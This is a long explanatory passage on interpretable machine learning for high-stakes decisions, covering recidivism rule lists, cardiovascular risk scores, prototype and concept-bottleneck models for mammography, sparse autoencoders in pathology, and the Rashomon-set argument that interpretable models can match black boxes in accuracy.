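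In the reply, a repeat of the experiment gave similar results, but algorithms did better than people on other datasets. The gap was widest when participants weren't told after each guess whether it was right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so the reply weakens the claim that people predict as well as algorithms. It doesn't justify keeping a formula secret, because a published formula can be just as accurate.

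None of these methods is very accurate. Angelino and colleagues' CORELS list is wrong for a third of defendants, and guessing the more common outcome for everyone would be right at least half the time. A readable model is also not necessarily fair. *Algorithmic fairness*, a review of regulation, describes an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The CORELS list has a similar racial disparity in its errors.

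### How large can an interpretable model be?

A list of four rules is interpretable, but people also call regression models interpretable however many inputs they have. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model is inherently explainable, to replace the usual appeal to intuition. Someone must divide the model into parts, state what each part does, and give evidence for each statement. They must then do the same for how the parts combine, until they have covered the whole model. The intended audience must be able to understand the statements and must accept the evidence. A model that fails the test may still be explainable in some other way.

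A regression with five inputs is easy to interpret, because its prediction is the sum of five separate effects. With 10,000 inputs, each coefficient is still easy to describe, but knowing that 10,000 effects add up doesn't help anyone understand a prediction. Such a model might still be interpretable if its inputs fell into meaningful groups, such as blood tests and medicines. A regression therefore doesn't stop being interpretable at a fixed size.

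Bektaş and Gönen describe methods that could help with cancer datasets, which may contain thousands of gene measurements. One adds a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, so the model uses only a few genes. Another selects whole biological pathways, the kind of groups that Merry and colleagues want. Bektaş and Gönen concede that simple scores may be less accurate on complex data.

Merry and colleagues argue that most dense neural networks fail the test. Even a tiny network with four inputs and two layers of 16 units has 336 connections, which form about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets, and nothing in its structure suggests which subsets do something meaningful. Finding the meaningful ones is easier than this number implies, because nobody would search blindly. A network with fewer connections might pass because its structure suggests where to divide it.

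Caruana and colleagues' readmission model is harder to check because it has more than 4,000 terms. Usually fewer than 100 of them matter for any one patient, and the software can list them by the size of their effect. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of readmission, mainly because of 19 hospital stays in the past year. A doctor can follow that prediction, but a hospital is unlikely to audit the whole model by checking thousands of curves for another error like the one about asthma.

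Merry and colleagues tried their test on PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate patients' five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The model has 12 inputs and three interactions. They used AI tools to draft a statement for each input, four for groups of inputs and one for the whole model, then checked the drafts by hand, but at least one mistake remained. According to the statement on smoking, former smokers' risk is 15–25% higher than that of people who never smoked, but the figures given as evidence show it is only 8–9% higher. The mistake is easy to spot because the claim and the evidence are side by side, but the test still depends on how well people check the statements.

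### Rules drafted by language models

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, use a language model to write the rules. Their system gives the model a statistical summary of the training data and prompts it for relevant medical knowledge, such as sensible thresholds for a blood test. The model then writes a short program of if-then rules or points. The system runs the program on patient data and reports the errors to the model, which makes small changes to the code. The system keeps every valid version, so a hospital can see what changed and when.

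On medical datasets including UK Biobank, a large British health study, the rules predicted about as well as leading conventional methods. They did best when there were few patients or the outcome was rare. The finished program makes the predictions, so its rules accurately explain those predictions even though a black box generated the rules. Unlike CORELS, the method doesn't prove that no better set of rules exists.

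The language model could also help when medical vocabulary changes, as when the American College of Radiology dropped "microlobulated". It can revise the existing rules that depend on the old term, and a radiologist can then review the changes.

Auditors would still have to ask where each threshold came from. A cut-off at age 65 might reflect the hospital's patients or something the language model had learned from textbooks. The error reports could also lead the model to a bad rule. On the 1990s pneumonia data, a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death would have reduced the errors, so someone with medical knowledge would have to reject it.

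### Proxies and causes

A coefficient that anyone can read is easy to mistake for the effect of a cause. PREDICT shows how misleading this can be. It calculates risk as

risk = 1 − S₀^exp(η)

where η is the sum of the patient's terms and S₀ is the chance that an average person stays free of cardiovascular disease for five years, 0.9832 for women. Take a woman of 56 who is average in every other respect but has a systolic blood pressure of 160, which is 31 above the mean. Each extra unit adds 0.0137, so η is 0.42 and her risk is 2.6%.

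Her doctor prescribes a drug that lowers her blood pressure to 140. Taking such a drug adds 0.34 to η, but each unit of pressure above the mean now adds only 0.0094. The new η is 0.44, and her risk is still 2.6%. If she entered 140 but left out the drug, she would get about 2%, and she might conclude from the difference that the drug was harming her.

The drug's coefficient is positive because doctors prescribe it to people who are already at higher risk, a problem known as confounding by indication. This makes a useful drug look dangerous, much as the extra care given to asthma patients made their dangerous condition look safe. PREDICT can still be a good guide to who needs treatment, but a doctor shouldn't use it to measure what the treatment achieved.

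An input can also be a proxy for something missing from the data. PREDICT estimates a 48% higher rate of cardiovascular disease for Māori women than for European women with the same values on its other inputs. Ethnicity is probably a proxy for causes that the model doesn't include. Leaving ethnicity out could underestimate some women's risk, and they could miss treatment as a result, but including it applies her group's average to each woman.

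The objection to proxies is stronger in court, because the score can count against the person it describes. The COMPAS questionnaire includes questions about whether defendants' parents were ever jailed and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The CORELS list has no such questions, but a person's record of offences depends on where police patrol as well as on what the person did. The outcome the rules predict has the same problem, because the records omit undetected offences. A defendant can read all four rules and still not know how much their predictions reflect policing rather than crime.

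## Image models built to show their reasoning

An additive model gives each input, such as age or temperature, its own curve. Curves for the pixels of a mammogram would be meaningless, because the same pixel position can show different things in different images. The pixel in row 900, column 400 may show fat in one woman and a tumour in another, and if the breast lies a centimetre further left, every value moves to a different position. An image model that people can follow therefore has to work with larger units. Some developers use parts of images, which the model compares with stored examples, and others use features that doctors already have names for. In both cases a neural network still does the first step, from pixels to parts or features, and nobody can read that step directly.

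### Matching a mass to stored examples

In 2019 Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, a network that identified birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are stored pieces of training images. Barnett and colleagues, most of them at Duke University, adapted it to mammograms. Their model, IAIA-BL, doesn't search for masses. It takes one that a radiologist has already marked, classifies its edge as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct or spiculated, and estimates the chance of cancer from the edge alone:

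1. The program cuts out the mass with some surrounding tissue and resizes the picture to 224 × 224 pixels.
2. Convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid of 14 × 14 cells and describe each cell with 512 numbers between 0 and 1.
3. The model compares all 196 cells with each of 11 prototypes, of which four are circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated. Each prototype is a list of 512 numbers from one cell of a training image. The distance d is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.
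4. It converts each distance into a similarity, s = log((d + 1) ÷ (d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps s finite when d is 0.
5. For each prototype, it averages the highest 5% of the similarities, which means nine cells.
6. It multiplies the 11 averages by weights and adds them up to get a score for each kind of edge.
7. A short formula converts the three scores into a probability of cancer.

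If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.21 for a perfect match, about 2.40 at a distance of 0.1, and 0.29 at a distance of 3, so close matches count far more than distant ones. Plain ProtoPNet uses only the best cell for each prototype. Barnett and colleagues average the best nine because the edge runs around the whole mass, and this also made the model more accurate.

The formula in the last step is

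y = 6 × spiculated − 10 × indistinct − 16 × circumscribed

t = (y − 155) ÷ 100

probability of cancer = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Suppose the similarities for the 55-year-old woman's mass add up to 12 for the spiculated prototypes, 3 for the indistinct ones and 4.5 for the circumscribed ones. Before the final adjustment of the weights, each prototype counts as +1 towards its own kind of edge and −1 towards the other two, so the spiculated score is 12 − 3 − 4.5 = 4.5, the indistinct score is −13.5 and the circumscribed score is −10.5. Then y = 27 + 135 + 168 = 330, and the probability is 85%.

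The radiologist can also see which cells produced each match and which training image each prototype came from. If the cells that matched the spiculated prototypes all lie on the old surgical scar, the radiologist can set those similarities to zero and repeat the sum, which gives 11%. This correction is rough, and 11% is still well above the biopsy threshold, but a Grad-CAM heat map would not have allowed any correction.

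Even a formula with three terms is easy to misread. Barnett and colleagues take it to mean that a high indistinct score points to a benign mass, which would surprise radiologists, who usually treat an indistinct edge as suspicious. But in the example above, a closer match with an indistinct prototype leaves y unchanged. For each point the match adds to the indistinct score, it takes a point off both the circumscribed and spiculated scores. The first change lowers y by 10, the second raises it by 16, and the third lowers it by 6.

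The display is most useful when the model is wrong. In one test case, IAIA-BL classified a spiculated mass as circumscribed. The highlighted cells covered only the smooth part of the edge, so a radiologist could see that the model had not used the spicules and disregard its classification.

### How mammography changed the design

Barnett and colleagues first tried plain ProtoPNet on their mammograms. It was accurate on the images they had set aside for checking, but some of its "spiculated" prototypes showed healthy tissue. The network had learned a confounder that occurred with spiculated masses in the data, and the prototypes made this visible.

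Mammograms with detailed labels are scarce, so instead of the usual remedy of collecting more images, a radiologist outlined the relevant part of the mass's edge on 30 images. During training, the program compares each prototype's similarity map with the outline and penalises any similarity outside it. It also penalises a prototype for matching anything in a mass with a different kind of edge. For images without an outline, it penalises matches outside the area of the lesion. Without a penalty, the prototypes agreed less well with the radiologist's outlines, but doubling the chosen value made the model less accurate.

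Two further training steps keep the explanation consistent with the computation. The program repeatedly replaces each prototype with the most similar cell from a real training image, because otherwise a prototype would be a list of numbers with no corresponding picture. It fits the cancer formula last, with the earlier layers fixed, so that this step cannot shift the "spiculated" score towards measuring malignancy.

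The data comprised 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke's hospitals. Barnett and colleagues dropped 41 masses with microlobulated edges because there were too few. They also dropped 579 with obscured edges because an obscured edge is weak evidence about cancer and usually leads to more imaging. Together, these exclusions removed 55% of the images. If a hospital gave the finished model an obscured mass, the model would still assign it to one of its three categories.

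The model classified the kind of edge correctly in 83% of 78 test images (95% confidence interval 75% to 92%). The table compares the model with plain ProtoPNet and with VGG-16, a standard black-box network. The last two rows give activation precision, Barnett and colleagues' term for the share of the most strongly highlighted 5% of pixels that fell in the right place.

| | IAIA-BL | Plain ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
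|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for kind of edge | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Highlighted pixels inside the lesion area | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Highlighted pixels inside the outlined edge | 41% | 24% | 21% |

IAIA-BL predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.91 for the radiologists who had labelled the images. With 75 test images, the confidence intervals overlap widely. The radiologists had more information than the model but worked on ordinary monitors.

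The comparison of highlighted pixels favours IAIA-BL, because its training penalised it for highlighting pixels outside the outlines and VGG-16's did not. The comparison still shows that the penalty worked, and that VGG-16 reached almost the same AUC as IAIA-BL with more than half of its highlighted pixels outside the lesion. A single radiologist labelled both the training and the test images, so the model could learn that person's habits. This may help explain why IAIA-BL agreed with the radiologist's labels more closely than radiologists in earlier studies had agreed with each other.

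In *FPN-IAIA-BL*, a follow-up from the same group, Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024) reported that IAIA-BL's prototypes often covered more than the lesion's edge, and sometimes the whole lesion, so the radiologist had to work out what about the edge mattered. Their new model can use grids as fine as 56 × 56 cells, and its prototypes pick out small stretches of the edge. Its average AUC was lower, at 0.88, which they attribute to the larger network being harder to train. The prototypes for indistinct edges often matched tissue outside the lesion, perhaps because healthy breast tissue also has soft boundaries.

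As with Grad-CAM, a finer grid doesn't show which property mattered, because two cells may be similar because both contain spicules or because both are bright. Each cell also depends on far more of the image than the small square it occupies on the map. In VGG-16, which supplies IAIA-BL's convolutional layers, each cell depends on an area up to 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, although the centre of that area has the most influence. Barnett and colleagues' claimed guarantee that the explanation matches the model's reasoning covers the arithmetic that follows the comparison, but not what made two cells similar.

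### An audit of prototypes

In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) checked all the prototypes of three prototype models, whereas most papers on such models print a few good examples. The team trained ProtoPNet and two later designs, BRAIxProtoPNet++ and PIP-Net, on whole mammograms from three public collections and compared them with black-box models, of which ConvNeXt was generally the strongest.

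| Model | AUC, CBIS-DDSM | AUC, VinDr-Mammo | AUC, CMMD | Prototypes linked to a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (black box) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 36% |
| BRAIxProtoPNet++ | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 30% |
| PIP-Net | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 28% |

The AUCs are close to the black box's, and BRAIxProtoPNet++ did better than the black box on one collection. For the last column, Pathak and colleagues took the ten training patches that best matched each prototype and counted the prototype as relevant if at least one patch contained the centre of a lesion that radiologists had annotated. About two thirds of the prototypes failed this lenient test.

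Many of the other prototypes showed normal tissue, the edge of the breast, the chest muscle or the black background, but could still affect the result because their weights were not zero. The relevant prototypes were rarely consistent. On average, only two to four of a prototype's ten patches showed its most common type of abnormality, a mass or a calcification (a speck of calcium). Some prototypes duplicated each other. ProtoPNet also used nearly all of its 400 prototypes for every image, which is more than a radiologist has time to check.

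Prototypes of normal tissue can be legitimate, because a model needs some evidence for "benign" and dense breast tissue is a risk factor. Pathak and colleagues expected some irrelevant prototypes but think these should carry little weight. The figures of 28–36% don't apply to IAIA-BL, which they did not audit and which starts from a marked lesion and trains on a radiologist's outlines. The figures do suggest that IAIA-BL needed those outlines.

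The audit weakens the claim that such models are interpretable by design. A prototype model computes its result from the comparisons it displays, so the display is faithful in that sense. But a mammogram's resemblance to a strip of black background gives a radiologist no medical reason for a biopsy. Pathak and colleagues conclude that a model with poor prototypes is no better than a black box. That goes slightly too far, because they found the faults by looking at the stored patches. A hospital could do the same before using the model on any patient, and a developer could delete the bad prototypes, as Barnett and colleagues suggest. The audit is also the kind of test that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted for "inherently interpretable" models.

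### Concept bottlenecks

When a model shows a picture of a similar edge, the radiologist still has to decide what makes the edges similar. A concept bottleneck model names the features it uses. One network predicts a list of concepts, which are features that people have names for, such as "spiculated margin", and a second model computes the result from that list alone.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the idea on 36,369 data points from a study of knee arthritis. Radiologists had graded the arthritis in each X-ray on a four-level scale and had scored ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways:

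- **Independent:** the second stage learns from the radiologists' concept scores.
- **Sequential:** the second stage learns from the concept scores that the finished first stage predicts.
- **Joint:** both stages train together, and the program minimises the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the concepts.

The three bottleneck models were at least as accurate as a standard network, with typical errors of 0.42 to 0.44 of a grade, compared with 0.44. They were less accurate at identifying 200 species of bird, getting 20–24% of the photographs wrong, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

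The main advantage is that a doctor can correct a concept and see the result change. If the first stage reports a bone spur that the radiologist recognises as an image artefact, the radiologist changes that entry and the second stage recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that accuracy rose well above that of the standard network. For the woman of 55, the radiologist could change "spiculated" to "no" because of the scar and keep the model's other findings.

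Breast imaging suits this design because radiologists already report in a standard vocabulary. *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (2024) describes a model tested on data from 994 women. Its concepts are the five properties that radiologists use to describe a mass on ultrasound: shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and the appearance of the tissue behind it. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) reports that when the developers of a later model removed the margin descriptors and retrained it, the AUC fell by 5.4% to 0.781, the largest drop for any group of descriptors. The drop shows how useful the margin labels are for training, but not how far the original model relied on the margin for a particular patient, because retraining produces a different model.

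To train a bottleneck model, someone has to label the concepts in every training image. Innani and colleagues report that in pathology these labels are expensive and vary between observers, and that there are still few strong examples of bottleneck models.

### Leakage

A concept score can carry information unrelated to the concept it is named for. Suppose a network scores spiky masses 0.91 for "spiculated" when the image comes from a hospital's newer scanner and 0.89 when it comes from the older one. A radiologist would read both scores as a clear yes. But if the second stage computes t = 200 × (score − 0.90) and converts t to a probability with the logistic function, 0.91 becomes an 88% chance of cancer and 0.89 becomes 12%. The predictions differ because of the scanner, but the explanation in both cases is that the mass is spiculated.

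Researchers call this leakage, and it also makes the model's estimate unreliable after a correction. If the radiologist confirms the finding by replacing 0.89 with 1, t becomes 20 and the estimate jumps from 12% to almost 100%, even though the radiologist only agreed with the model.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, demonstrated leakage on the same knee X-rays by limiting each model to one concept. For one of the ten concepts, a model given the radiologists' true scores had a typical error of 0.80 of a grade, roughly the best that concept allows. The jointly trained model had an error of 0.44 with the same single concept, almost as low as the 0.42 it had with all ten. Most of the information it used to predict the grade must therefore have been hidden in its concept score. Joint training encourages this because it rewards more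 accurate grade predictions and tolerates small errors in the concept score.

Independent training largely prevented leakage, with an error of 0.79 for that concept. With all ten concepts, the independent model's error was 0.44, only slightly worse than the joint model's, so preventing leakage barely reduced accuracy on these X-rays. Margeloiu and colleagues also found that the error fell to 0.16 with the radiologists' own scores for all ten concepts. A doctor who corrects the concepts could therefore make the grade much more accurate, provided the second stage uses them as concepts.

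IAIA-BL is close to a sequential bottleneck model whose concepts are three kinds of edge. Its cancer formula cannot change the edge scores, so training does not push them to carry extra information about cancer. A little could still get through because the scores are continuous. In the knee study, the sequential model had an error of 0.75, although the concept it used should have allowed an error no lower than 0.80.

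*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that ordinary accuracy tests miss leakage because it doesn't directly reduce performance. It proposes training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's predicted concepts. If the second classifier gives better diagnoses, the predicted concepts contain extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) adds separate scores for leakage about the diagnosis and leakage between concepts, and includes pairs of models that perform about equally well but leak by different amounts.

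Another test retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the diagnosis. If the model still predicts the diagnosis well, it is getting diagnostic information some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test among others and finds strong leakage in LF-CBM, a "label-free" design that avoids the cost of human labels. Avoiding that cost is less of an advantage if the concept names no longer describe what the scores contain.

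Some researchers defend leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the model's version of a concept (Ĉ) gives more information (I) about the diagnosis (Y) than the true concept (C) does. A model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts can lose a lot of accuracy, so several designs add a bypass, a direct connection that carries other information from the image to the final stage.

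The argument is somewhat persuasive in cancer imaging, where nobody has a complete list of the signs. An open bypass is also better than a hidden one, because the developer can measure how much each prediction depends on it. But the bypass can carry traces of the scanner as easily as an undiscovered sign of cancer. A radiologist would need to know whether the woman's 85% came mainly from the named findings or from the bypass.

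### Sparse autoencoders

Concept bottlenecks require people to choose the concepts before training. With a sparse autoencoder, developers instead look for features that a network has already learned, then name them. The network is usually a foundation model, a large model trained on many images and reused for different tasks. Innani and colleagues note that making these models larger doesn't make them more interpretable.

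A foundation model for pathology might describe a tile of tissue with 1,536 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning. In the autoencoder that *SCALE* (2026) describes, an encoder turns these into 12,288 new numbers, called features, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original 1,536 from them. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ zᵢ

where x is the original description, x̂ the rebuilt one, and zᵢ the value of feature i, which cannot be negative. The second term makes every active feature costly, so the program learns to describe each tile with a small number of them. The hope is that each feature then corresponds to one thing, such as a type of gland. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

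A few features can carry most of the useful information. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the performance of the full descriptions, and a language model described what the features represented. Naming features requires a suitable vocabulary. For mammography, *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) used 369 relevant concepts compiled with two radiologists, plus 394 unrelated ones for comparison.

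*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) applied the method to Mammo-CLIP, a foundation model trained on mammograms and their reports. The autoencoder produced 16,384 features. When Nakka kept about ten of the features most active for a finding and set the rest to zero, the model's AUC was in several cases almost as high as before. For suspicious calcifications, seven of the top ten features were strongly active inside the area that radiologists had marked. For masses, three of the top ten scored zero for overlap with the marked areas.

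One feature responded to the image background and stayed active whether or not there was a calcification. Nakka reports that some background features nevertheless influenced the model's decisions. A single heat map would have combined them with the useful features, whereas the autoencoder separates them. Nakka analysed a finished model, so the explanation is post hoc, but a developer can test it by switching off one feature and measuring the effect.

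The features can also be part of the model itself. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) describes such a system for prostate biopsies. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands, from Gleason pattern 3 to the more aggressive patterns 4 and 5. The system's autoencoder represents each small area of tissue with 2,048 features, about 48 of them active at a time. Zafeiriou and colleagues then trained it further on tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands. This linked 69 features to six named structures.

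A second network uses all 2,048 features to assign the patterns. To test whether it relied on the named features, Zafeiriou and colleagues set them to zero and measured how much less tissue the network assigned to each pattern. As a control, they did the same with 20 random sets of unnamed features, each as numerous and active as the named ones.

| Gleason pattern | Named features removed | Change in tissue assigned to the pattern | Range for random removals |
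|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | 34 | −54% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | 20 | −88% | −15% to +31% |

These figures come from 100 slides; on all 506 test slides, the losses were 98%, 49% and 90%. The control was needed because removing any features gives the network an unfamiliar input, which could have changed its output whatever the features were named. Few explanations in cancer imaging are supported by such direct evidence.

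About half of the pattern 4 results remained, however, so pattern 4 results depend partly on unnamed features, which the second network also reads. A pathologist who sees a map of cribriform glands beside a pattern 4 result is therefore seeing only some of the evidence. Zafeiriou and colleagues expected this, since pattern 4 is the broadest of the three patterns and the system has no features for one of its structures, glomeruloid glands. Removing the features for well-formed glands, a sign of pattern 3, increased the tissue assigned to pattern 4 by 52%. The network had apparently been using those features as evidence against the higher grade, which a map of pattern 4 structures would not show.

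Earlier research found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features, so features named after training may not reappear in another run. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated their training seven times, three of them with new autoencoders. The maps for five of the six structures were almost equally accurate each time, with AUCs varying by less than 0.01. The AUC for comedonecrosis, dead tissue inside a gland that is a sign of pattern 5, ranged from 0.72 to 0.86, so a pathologist should trust that map less.

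The system's performance still depended on the scanner. On biopsies scanned with a Leica machine, it agreed with three pathologists about as well as they agreed with each other. On Hamamatsu scans of the same biopsies, its agreement with two of the three fell markedly, and the named features made up a smaller share of the activity in tumour tissue. All three pathologists placed one biopsy in the highest grade group. The system did the same from the Leica scan but gave a lower grade from the Hamamatsu scan.

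## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Scores and rule lists have often matched black boxes, and prototype models for mammograms have come within a few points of them. Many developers still assume that a model has to give up accuracy to become interpretable. Rudin calls this a myth, and her argument has three premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation can't match the model fully, so it must sometimes be wrong about it.
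2. For many datasets, a large number of different models fit about equally well.
3. If those models are numerous and varied enough, at least one of them is probably interpretable.

She concludes that anyone building a system for high-stakes decisions should look for that interpretable model instead of explaining a black box.

The first premise is too strong. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that the user can't tell when. This applies when the explanation is a second model that imitates the black box. But a counterfactual, such as the lender's statement that an income of 50,000 would have led to approval, can be exactly true and still leave most of the model undescribed. Whether interpretable models are less accurate depends on the other two premises.

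### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman named the second premise the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 Japanese film in which four characters describe the same crime in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where F is the family of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error the developer will tolerate. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the family that is wrong at most 31% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to the set.

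In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect with credit records from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. They used seven methods to predict who would default on a loan. The AUCs ranged from 0.757 for a random forest to 0.806 for an interpretable additive model, with an eight-layer neural network at 0.792. A decision tree with only seven end points was right about 72% of the time, roughly as often as the best black boxes. FICO had released the data for a competition in explaining black boxes, and the organisers had not expected an interpretable model to do as well as one.

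These models reached similar accuracy in different ways. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled the data on how much of their available credit people were using, logistic regression's error rose by 23%, but the additive model's error did not change. The explanation a rejected applicant gets could therefore depend on which of several equally good models the lender chose.

Theory predicts a large Rashomon set when the outcome is noisy, meaning that people with the same inputs can have different outcomes. This is partly because noise makes a model's error rate harder to measure precisely. In a test on 1,000 patients, a model with a true error rate of 30% will usually show an error rate between 27% and 33%, so the test cannot tell many models apart. If the true rate is 2%, the range is only about 1% to 3%.

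*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) also describes how developers respond to noise. Noise makes complex models fit chance patterns in the training data, so they do worse on new data. Developers then switch to a simpler family of models, where good models make up a larger share of the family (a higher Rashomon ratio). The paper shows this higher ratio on 19 datasets. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, it proves that noise in the inputs raises the Rashomon ratio.

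A second condition is that simple models can approximate complex ones. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ. Any region of radius δ inside the Rashomon set then contains a simple model, so if four such regions fit in the set without overlapping, it contains at least four simple models. This proves that the simple models exist, but finding them can take a lot of computation.

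Semenova and colleagues suggest comparing several standard methods on a dataset as an easy first check. If the methods score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and searching for an interpretable model is worth the effort. Similar scores are only a hint, because all the methods could be missing the same pattern.

The theory gives less reason to expect interpretable models to match black boxes on images. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision, which she classes as a non-noisy problem because a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Mammography is partly like this, since a mass is either cancer or not and a biopsy can usually establish which. Predicting who will develop cancer within five years is much noisier, because two women with nearly identical mammograms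 can have different outcomes. An interpretable model should therefore have a better chance of matching a black box at predicting risk than at finding tumours.

### Mirai and AsymMirai

Mirai is a black box that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer for each of the next five years. Its developers trained it on screening mammograms from 56,786 patients. A convolutional network first turns each of the four standard images, two of each breast, into a grid of features. A transformer, a network that can combine information from all parts of its input, then merges the four grids and estimates the risk.

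In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) gave Mirai mirrored images, so that a woman's two breasts looked identical. Mirai rated all these examinations as low-risk, even those with lesions that needed attention, so it evidently depended on differences between the left and right breast.

They then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around those differences. It keeps Mirai's convolutional network but replaces the transformer with three steps:

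1. For each of the two views, it compares the features of the left and right breast at many locations.
2. It finds the window, covering one twenty-fifth of the view, where the difference is largest.
3. It averages the largest differences from the two views, and the result is the risk score.

The software can draw the window on the mammogram, and the drawing is faithful because the score comes from that window. But the radiologist learns only where the breasts differ, not how they differ, for example in density, texture or the presence of a faint mass, because that information is in features that nobody can interpret.

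The study used 210,067 screening mammogram examinations from 81,824 patients in a collection from Emory University in Atlanta. Donnelly and colleagues compared the models on a part of the collection that they had not used for training:

| Group | Mirai, AUC | AsymMirai, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Risk within one year, 16,314 patients | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Risk within five years, 5,419 patients | 0.71 | 0.66 |
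| Risk within one year, ages 50–70 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Risk within five years, ages 50–70 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The difference in performance between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.002 at one year and below 0.001 at five). These values come from a paired test, which is a better guide than whether the confidence intervals overlap, because both models were tested on the same mammograms. Donnelly and colleagues note that the intervals overlap and describe the performance as similar, which is a little generous. The difference is larger in the age group that includes the woman of 55, but there was hardly any difference at five years among women under 50.

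The two models' scores also had a correlation of only about 0.7, so AsymMirai accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores and is an incomplete explanation of Mirai. Its AUC was five points lower than Mirai's, but other interpretable designs might not lose as much. Both models were less accurate for African American women than for white women, which Donnelly and colleagues attribute to the convolutional network the models share and its training data.

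AsymMirai has some advantages that AUC doesn't measure. The window showed that one patient's high score came from badly positioned breasts and another's from harmless specks of calcium. Mirai also rated both women as high-risk, but without showing why. But AsymMirai was wrong about a third patient because an implant was missing from one image, while Mirai correctly gave a low risk.

The window can also help identify which predictions to trust more. When it stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next, AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92. That figure is based on 183 patients, and only five of the 549 in the wider group with a stable window developed cancer, so a few more cases could change it considerably. Donnelly and colleagues also looked for patients whose Mirai scores stayed stable, but this did not reliably identify Mirai's better predictions.

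### What a gap in accuracy costs

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer. A model that is two percentage points less sensitive would miss 12 more cancers, and one that is one point less specific would recall 994 more of the 99,400 healthy women for further tests.

At the American rates given earlier, 994 extra recalls might lead to 100 to 200 unnecessary biopsies. The 2% threshold for biopsy implies that one missed cancer is as bad as 49 unnecessary biopsies, so 12 missed cancers are as bad as 588. A hospital that applied this weighting consistently would consider the two-point loss of sensitivity more serious than the extra recalls.

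A difference in AUC is harder to interpret, but five points can be a lot. If the scores of women with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width, and each model flags 10% of the healthy women, AUCs of 0.84 and 0.79 correspond to sensitivities of about 55% and 44%. Among 600 women with cancer, the black box would flag over 60 more. That number is too large to dismiss, although these women would not necessarily come to harm without the flag, because hospitals would use such a model to offer extra scans and would still screen everyone in the ordinary way.

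Interpretability can also recover some accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because her team could follow the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. AsymMirai could similarly help a hospital by revealing that staff often position patients badly. It is unknown whether such corrections would be enough to detect 60 cancers that would otherwise be missed.

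Rudin proposes that the law should forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would still allow Mirai, at least if the alternative were AsymMirai, which is less accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) would require whoever deploys a black box to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. That is nearly impossible for images, since nobody can search every design. Rudin's weaker proposal, that companies should have to report how well interpretable methods did on the same task, is more practical. A hospital could then decide for itself whether five points of AUC were worth more than seeing which part of the image the model used.

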